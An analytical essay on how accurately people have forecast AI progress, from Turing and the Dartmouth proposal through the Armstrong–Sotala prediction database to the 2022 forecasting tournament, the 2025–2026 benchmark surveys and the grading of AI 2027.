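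Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, wrote on his blog at the end of that year that human-level AGI was most likely to arrive in 2025, with a mean estimate of 2028. His distribution was log-normal, with a longer tail on the late side. If the curve starts in 2010, its median is around 2027, and 80% of the probability falls between about 2021 and 2036. Like Kurzweil, Legg reasoned from the growth of computing power, and he has said that Kurzweil's book influenced him, so their forecasts aren't independent.

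| Forecaster | Prediction | Main basis | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Interrogators right at most 70% of the time after five minutes | Size of the program and the work of writing it | About 2000 | About 25 years late |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Computer chess champion | Early working programs | 1967 | 1997 |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines capable of any human work | Early working programs | 1980 | Missed |
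| Good, 1962 | Explosion of machine-led progress | A guess | 1978 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | Programs for games, mathematics and language | 1990s | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | Human-level AI | Brain estimate and computer speeds | About 2010 | Computers fast enough, AI missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Hardware trend | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Turing test | Hardware trend | 2029 | Open under the strict rules |
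| Legg, 2010 | Human-level AGI | Hardware trend | Mean of 2028 | Open |

Moravec's is the only hardware-based date in the table that has clearly passed, and it was wrong too. The other hardware-based dates look better mainly because the forecasters started later, so they are weak evidence that hardware trends predict AGI better than knowledge of programs does. Legg's mean was 18 years ahead and Good's 1962 date was 16 years ahead. If AGI arrives in 2028, much of the difference in their accuracy will be due to Legg writing 48 years later.

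### A plausible proposal and an implausible critic

Armstrong and colleagues compare the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop with a 1965 attack on AI by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to consider whether anyone at the time would have known which to believe.

The Dartmouth organisers proposed that ten people spend two months trying to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. The organisers were McCarthy, Minsky, Claude Shannon (the founder of information theory) and Nathaniel Rochester (the designer of an important IBM computer). They divided the problem into parts and knew, for example, that searching every possibility would be far too slow. Computers were already doing mathematics that otherwise required highly trained people, so there was little reason to expect that understanding an English sentence would be harder. Armstrong and colleagues think a neutral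 observer would have found the proposal very convincing, and that few plausible predictions have turned out so wrong. They think the organisers mistook an informal understanding of ideas such as language for an ability to describe them precisely to a machine.

The verdict is slightly harsh if the Dartmouth proposal is read literally. The proposal promised only "a significant advance" on one or more of the problems it listed, and gave no date for human-level AI. Its premise, that every feature of intelligence can in principle be precisely described, doesn't indicate how long the work would take.

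Dreyfus had studied the AI programs of the time closely, though he had no background in computing. In his report for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that AI research kept repeating a pattern in which a program succeeded at something simple, its makers announced great things, and the next step proved unexpectedly hard. He thought people rely on context and unconscious recognition to understand ambiguous sentences, and that programs following explicit rules could not do the same. The optimism later faded for roughly these reasons.

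Dreyfus went wrong when he generalized from those programs to all computers. He thought researchers might be near the limit of what computers could do, and that in the long run intelligence would need machines that weren't digital. Muehlhauser reads him more kindly, because elsewhere in the report Dreyfus makes clear that by "digital computer" he means one programmed with the methods of the day. Armstrong and colleagues reject such reinterpretations. On either reading, Dreyfus did not foresee that new methods would overcome his objections on ordinary digital computers.

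His case is good evidence that studying a design can show where it will stall. But he gave no date for AGI, and his reasons for expecting rule-following programs to fail could not be used to predict when someone would invent a better kind. Likewise, people who examine today's language models and identify a missing ingredient cannot tell from that when someone will supply it.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a reasonable person in 1965 would have believed the experts over Dreyfus, and would have been wrong. But the experts disagreed among themselves, so the choice wasn't only between them and a philosopher. Shannon, who had helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, said in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which components worked in groups and no single component had an easily described job. His description resembles a modern neural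 network. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came, and that he expected no spectacular results from simulated nerve cells for a decade or two.

At the same 1961 discussion, Minsky said it was possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times faster than that machine. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who said he was no expert on computers, told the optimists that these were nice bets and asked how long he would have to wait.

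Muehlhauser guesses that with fewer than fifteen hours of study in the 1960s he might well have believed Simon and Minsky, and that with more than forty he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admits he can't really know, because he now knows what happened next. If he is right, detailed knowledge of the programs would have helped, but mostly by making him less confident of an early date.

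### Ninety-five dates and a mislabelled column

Only a handful of forecasters are famous, so Armstrong and Sotala tried to look at the whole record. Two researchers had searched the literature for them and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to one year, using the midpoint where a forecaster had given a range.

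Armstrong and Sotala reported that 62 of the predicted dates came from experts and 33 from other people, and that the two groups' predictions were almost indistinguishable. Of the expert dates, 21 (34%) were 16 to 25 years after the prediction, compared with 13 (39%) of the non-expert dates. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They concluded that experts added nothing. Research on expertise gave them reason to expect this, because experts do best when they get quick feedback on whether they were right, and AI forecasters almost never get it.

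They also tested a popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found little support for it. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check put AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The comparison of experts with non-experts became well known, and Armstrong and colleagues repeated it in 2014. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that it rested on a spreadsheet error. The published data had no column identifying experts, but it had one for how each forecaster had reached the date. One possible entry was "expert authority", meaning the date rested on an expert's unexplained opinion. Exactly 62 predictions had that entry, and the comparison treated them as the expert predictions. It therefore counted an AI researcher who gave reasons as a non-expert and a journalist who relied on what researchers had told him as an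 expert.

Good, Moravec and Kurzweil were each classed as both expert and non-expert, because they had explained one prediction but not another. Marcus Hutter, who had developed a mathematical theory of general intelligence, was classed as a non-expert, while Darrach, who had given Turing's first name as "Ronald", was classed as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. Their finding now shows only that dates resting on unexplained expert opinion look much like the others, which is little evidence about whether expertise helps.

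Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who had made them:

| Group | Dates 10 to 25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All groups | 36% | 22% |

People trying to build general systems expected AGI much sooner than other AI researchers did, though Armstrong warns that the data are very sparse. They may have known something their colleagues didn't, but it is at least as likely that people who already expect AGI soon choose to work on it. The table also can't show which group was right, because it compares their predicted dates with each other and not with the date AGI actually arrives.

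### What ordinary computer scientists thought in 1972

A 1972 poll gives a better idea of what the field believed. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. About 27% expected a computer with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected it in more than 50 years.

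Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that the median answer in Michie's 1972 poll was fifty years, further ahead than in almost all later surveys. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence was only 24 years ahead. The typical computer scientist of 1972 was therefore more cautious than the typical AI researcher in 2023, and much more cautious than Simon or Minsky. But the poll seems to have offered only about five possible answers, so some people who chose fifty years may have meant thirty-five. Respondents also weren't asked how confident they were.

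The median forecast was for 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. If AGI arrives around 2030, that fifty-year forecast will have been about eight years early. The respondents made it without knowing anything about transformers, although some of their accuracy was probably luck. Michie wrote that forecasting lacked an objective basis and that he could only collect opinions.

Grace counts 63 answers in this poll and only 11 other predictions from before 1980 in the database. Armstrong and Sotala appear to have entered the whole poll as a single prediction, so their graph would show several of Good's guesses but count dozens of ordinary researchers only once.

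### How much so selected a record can show

Muehlhauser thinks the popular story, that experts have been promising AGI in twenty years ever since Dartmouth, exaggerates how optimistic the field was and for how long. He agrees that some early researchers were far too optimistic, and he places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. Some researchers were cautious even then. In 1960, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote that people and computers might work as partners for fifteen years before machines could do much military thinking alone, and added that the fifteen might be 10 or 500.

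The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, which companies bought for narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders. AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984, when they feared that other people's expectations were too high. The database has only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three were based on extrapolating computing power. The record therefore contains one clear period of overoptimism about AGI, centred on a few famous people, rather than a regular series of failures.

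The later predictions are not a random sample either. In an edited version of the database, which has 65 forecasts, Muehlhauser counts 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. That leaves 19 others (he writes 29, probably by mistake). The people who assembled the collection had ties to the same futurists, and might have found quite different forecasts if they had known other people. People who expect AGI soon also have more reason to publish a date than people who don't.

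Even in a larger sample, every date that has passed would count as a failure, whatever method produced it, because AGI has not arrived. No forecast could yet have turned out too late. Suppose AGI will arrive in 2035, and a hundred forecasters had spread their dates evenly between 1970 and 2100. Their average would be exactly right, but in 2026 the record would show 43 failures and no successes. So the fact that all the old dates failed doesn't show that forecasters as a group are too optimistic.

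Predictions of smaller steps are better evidence, because some of them have come true. Simon and Newell's chess date was thirty years too early, and the volunteers rejected almost half of Kurzweil's statements about 2009. These results suggest that even well-informed people should give wide ranges when they look ten years ahead. Dreyfus's opponents knew the leading programs and still gave bad dates, so that knowledge is not enough to predict a date well.

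The record provides little evidence on whether predicting AGI's arrival requires knowing how it will be built. Good's range of 1972 to 1989 and Moravec's date of about 2010 were wrong, which fits the precision thesis, but too few narrow predictions have reached their dates to give a reliable failure rate. They also can't be compared with predictions based on a known design, because nobody who gave a date before 2010 knew the design of an AGI.

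## Have specialists forecast better than others since 2021?

Nobody can yet check a forecast of when AGI will arrive, but since 2021 researchers have asked people to forecast milestones that could be checked within a few years, such as an AI reaching a certain test score or winning a medal. Some of these researchers recorded AI specialists' forecasts separately from everyone else's. If knowing how AI systems work improves forecasts, the specialists should have been more accurate on the questions that have resolved.

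### A contest about a mathematics test

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, asked forecasters to predict the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by June of each of the next four years. The benchmarks included MATH, which contains problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exam questions from school to postgraduate level. The forecasters competed for $5,000 in prizes per question on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Steinhardt reports the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

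The best score on MATH was 6.9% at the time. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. They did better on the other two benchmarks, slightly underestimating progress at recognising actions in videos and slightly overestimating it at recognising images altered to fool the system.

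The size of the MATH error was partly due to luck. Google published the 50.3% score, from a model called Minerva, on the day the question closed. If it had waited a day, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked a little too optimistic.

Steinhardt thinks most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. Although his group wrote the MATH test, he was surprised that the forecasters expected models to score above 50% by 2025. He considered himself more optimistic about progress than most of his colleagues, and at least one person had told the group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. But no sample of researchers recorded forecasts in advance, so his view of how they would have done is a guess.

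General forecasting skill didn't help much either. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and an interest in AI. Minerva's 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. One reader of his post suggested that they could have used the rate at which scores rise after a new benchmark appears as a base rate. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster with a list of such cases could have given a score of 50% on MATH a reasonable chance without knowing anything about architecture.

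The next year Steinhardt published his own forecasts, with reasons, and checked them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. He had named most of the improvements that raised the MATH score, though he forgot that bigger models would also train on more data. On MMLU he had correctly expected most of the gain to come from scaling. His knowledge of how developers improve models seems to have helped him, but he answered only two questions, and by his own account the crowd on the public forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better.

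A commenter on the post avoided forecasting the MMLU score because they knew GPT-4's result months before the public did. Knowing the score was more useful for answering that question than any understanding of the model's design.

### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, some were specialists in fields such as AI, climate or nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on general questions. They made their own forecasts and then tried to persuade each other.

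By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had assigned to four AI results that later happened. The last two rows are averages over the four results, and the final row uses the logarithmic score.

| Result | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
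| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average probability | 24.6% | 9.7% |
| Average logarithmic score | −1.55 | −2.60 |

The specialists did better on all four questions, although the results surprised them too. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the specialists' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But they are far from independent, because they all reflect language models improving faster than people expected. If they count as one surprise, the ratio is only about three to one.

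Some of the specialists' lead may also have come from knowing about recent results. In the first round, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score would pass 55% by 2024. Minerva's score of 50.3% came out around the time those forecasts were due, and Steinhardt suspects the specialists may have heard about it sooner. That knowledge would still be relevant, but it is about measured performance, which anyone can look up.

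Close study of AI did not make the Olympiad result look likely either. In late 2021, during a long argument about how suddenly AI would improve, Paul Christiano gave an AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference. An educated sample of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

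The specialists' success on AI is hard to interpret because they also expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters on the climate questions, where they were less accurate. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the specialists.

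The individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule. The choice of questions somewhat favored the rules, because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

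Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues (2021) tested specialists against trends more directly in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*. They compared the 2019 costs of six technologies with forecasts that energy specialists had made in earlier surveys, and with forecasts from simple models that used only past costs and either the passage of time or the total amount produced so far. Overall the models did better. The specialists knew the competing designs well, while the models, like Farmer and Lafond's, ignored them, so this is fairly strong evidence for the optional thesis where good cost data exist. But nearly all the forecasts, from both specialists and models, underestimated how fast costs would fall. The hydrogen specialists instead overestimated it.

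### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters predicted benchmark results much better in 2025. At the start of the year, the AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress to the public, asked 421 people where several measures would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
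|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; skilled people score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

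About 73% of the respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Many also gave an interval that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these intervals contained the result, which is very good calibration, but on revenue only 58% did.

The accuracy on FrontierMath was partly a coincidence. While the survey was open, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best reported score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was too low before this jump and too high after it, so the errors partly cancelled. The Epoch AI researcher who wrote the analysis had also forecast too high, even though Epoch AI runs FrontierMath and he knew the test unusually well. In May 2025 he expected the score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast.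 He now thinks he read too much into o3's jump and the problems' difficulty labels.

People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Two people can agree about next year's scores and disagree by decades about AGI if one of them thinks benchmarks are weak evidence of how well AI can do real work. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who helped write AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is several decades away.

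*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute project that now surveys 339 experts every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

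The experts were probably too cautious, but their error may be smaller than the five years it appears to be, because the test had only fifteen problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, whereas the previous leaders had solved one each. A model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would solve five or more out of fifteen about 5% of the time, and the chance that at least one model does so is higher when several leading models take the test.

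In April and May 2026, the panel forecast what METR's 80% time horizon, then 1.5 hours, would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That was most of the increase that experts and superforecasters expected by the end of the year, with more than seven months left.

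The panel's medians match METR's long-run trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months. At that rate, 1.5 hours in late April becomes 3.4 or 3.5 hours by the end of December, almost exactly what the experts and superforecasters expected. Doubling every four months, the faster pace since 2024, would give about 6.4 hours. Whether or not the panellists extrapolated from that trend, the choice between the two published growth rates mattered far more here than being a specialist, since even the public's median was only half an hour below the experts'.

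The groups differed more when the Institute asked when an AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. In May 2026, AI could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes at that success rate. Even if that length doubled only every seven months, as it used to, it would reach eight hours by early 2027, so the superforecasters seem closer than the experts on this question.

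In contrast, Todd (2026) concludes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months. He finds that AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he also says his own forecasts for the end of 2026 were too low.

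### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 was a much more specific forecast than any survey answer. Its writers included Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, and Lifland, a forecaster with a strong general record. In early 2026 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. It later revised that figure to closer to 75%.

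At 65% of the predicted pace, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. The scenario has AI companies building a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after its publication. If events continue at 65% of the predicted pace, that moves to March 2028, or to November 2027 at 75%. Both dates assume that the percentage stays constant, which is doubtful because the scenario's pace increases sharply once AI does most of the research.

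This is a good result so far for such a detailed scenario. However, the writers graded themselves, and most of the predictions they could check covered the first months, when the scenario differs least from a simple extrapolation of trends. Even Naam, who thinks data from real work contradict the scenario, calls the forecasters "stunningly accurate" in many cases. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that by November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, Kokotajlo had returned to expecting an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, in 2027 "after all".

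Lifland also forecast scores on the MATH benchmark in 2021, and he expected much slower progress than occurred. Minerva's score was even further outside his distribution than outside Hypermind's, and he later called his forecast "quite poor". After a few years of working on AI timelines, he erred in the other direction, predicting somewhat faster progress than occurred.

### What sceptics ruled out and company heads promised

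Some well-known forecasts depend directly on a view of what language models can become. Several of these have resolved, at least in part.

| Forecaster | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022 | Training on text will never teach a model that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong about the answers models give |
| Chollet, 2024 | Scaling up language models will not solve his ARC puzzles | Right about scaling alone, but o3 did well within months |
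| Musk, 2024 | AI will be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Marcus, 2025 | No AGI in 2025 | Right by most definitions |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and change what companies produce | Disputed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | Missed for the industry as a whole |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that can find new insights will probably arrive in 2026 | Right, if the Millennium Prize solution holds up |
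| Marcus, 2024 | AI will manage fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027 | Open |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI will match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027 | Open |
| LeCun | Language models will not lead to human-level AI | Open |

LeCun gave the example of the table in a 2022 podcast interview, and said that not even a "GPT-5000" would learn it. Models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. He still argues that they do so by drawing on similar text, and that they understand the physical world less well than a cat does. That may be true, but it is a different claim from his original one and much harder to test.

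François Chollet's prediction held up better. He called o3's score on his puzzles a genuine breakthrough, and pointed out that nobody could have achieved it by giving GPT-4 more computation. He considered o3 a new kind of system because he thought it searched through possible chains of reasoning. OpenAI's researchers described it more modestly, as a language model trained with more reinforcement learning. Either way, Chollet, like Dreyfus, was right about a limit of the old method but couldn't tell from it how soon someone would get past it. In 2025 he said that he expected AGI in about five years instead of ten.

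The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay in March 2022 called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Critics have quoted the title at him after almost every new model since. He replies that he meant unreliable reasoning and invented facts, which later models still produce, and that he never denied other kinds of progress. His unresolved bet with Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, is easier to score. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. At those odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even, although people don't always make charity bets for the expected value.

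Company heads have mostly missed in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned scorecard, counts only one of five settled forecasts as correct, the one predicting an Olympiad gold medal. The misses include forecasts by Musk and Amodei, as well as Altman's forecast about agents. The compilers look for the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be bolder than average, so a low success rate is unsurprising.

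Amodei replied in October 2025 that the 90% figure was already true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with, but his forecast had not been limited to those companies. Altman wrote in June 2025 that agents capable of real cognitive work had arrived. His forecast is hard to call a clear miss, because he had said only that they "may" join the workforce. Musk moved his date to 2026 or 2027. Todd suggests expecting whatever company heads promise within six months to take between six and 18 months.

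The fifth forecast on the scorecard dates from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Hospitals are still training them. Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only the reading of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Few people understood the architecture better than he did, but the date also depended on what radiologists' work involves.

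### Knowledge or optimism?

In the 2022 tournament, the specialists gave higher probabilities to fast AI progress, and progress was fast. People who expected a lot from AI would have scored well too, whatever they knew. Looking at specialists who aren't optimists can help separate knowledge from optimism. LeCun and Hinton shared a Turing Award for their work on deep learning, but LeCun underestimated what language models would soon be able to do, and Hinton overestimated how much image recognition would change radiology. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

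Optimists are also more likely to take part in surveys. Most respondents to the 2025 survey came from the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The best-known forecasters of early AGI also belong to a small circle. For example, Mother Jones reports that Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, is married to Christiano. When several people in such a group revise their dates in the same month, their revisions are closer to one piece of evidence than to several independent ones.

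None of the contests tested knowledge of architecture by itself. The organisers compared people by profession or forecasting record, and an "AI expert" might be an engineer at a leading company, an economist or a policy researcher. Nobody seems to have run a fairer test of the strict thesis, which would give some forecasters the details of unreleased models and others only the published scores.

It is also uncertain whether success on questions like these carries over to AGI. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions barely correlated with forecasters' beliefs about the risks of the coming century. Experts and superforecasters now hardly differ on AGI itself. LEAP asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. It defined AGI as an affordable system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in their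 occupations. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

The tournament's participants did disagree about one question more directly about AGI, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The specialists' logarithmic score will be 2.2 better than the superforecasters' if he does, and less than 0.1 worse if he doesn't.
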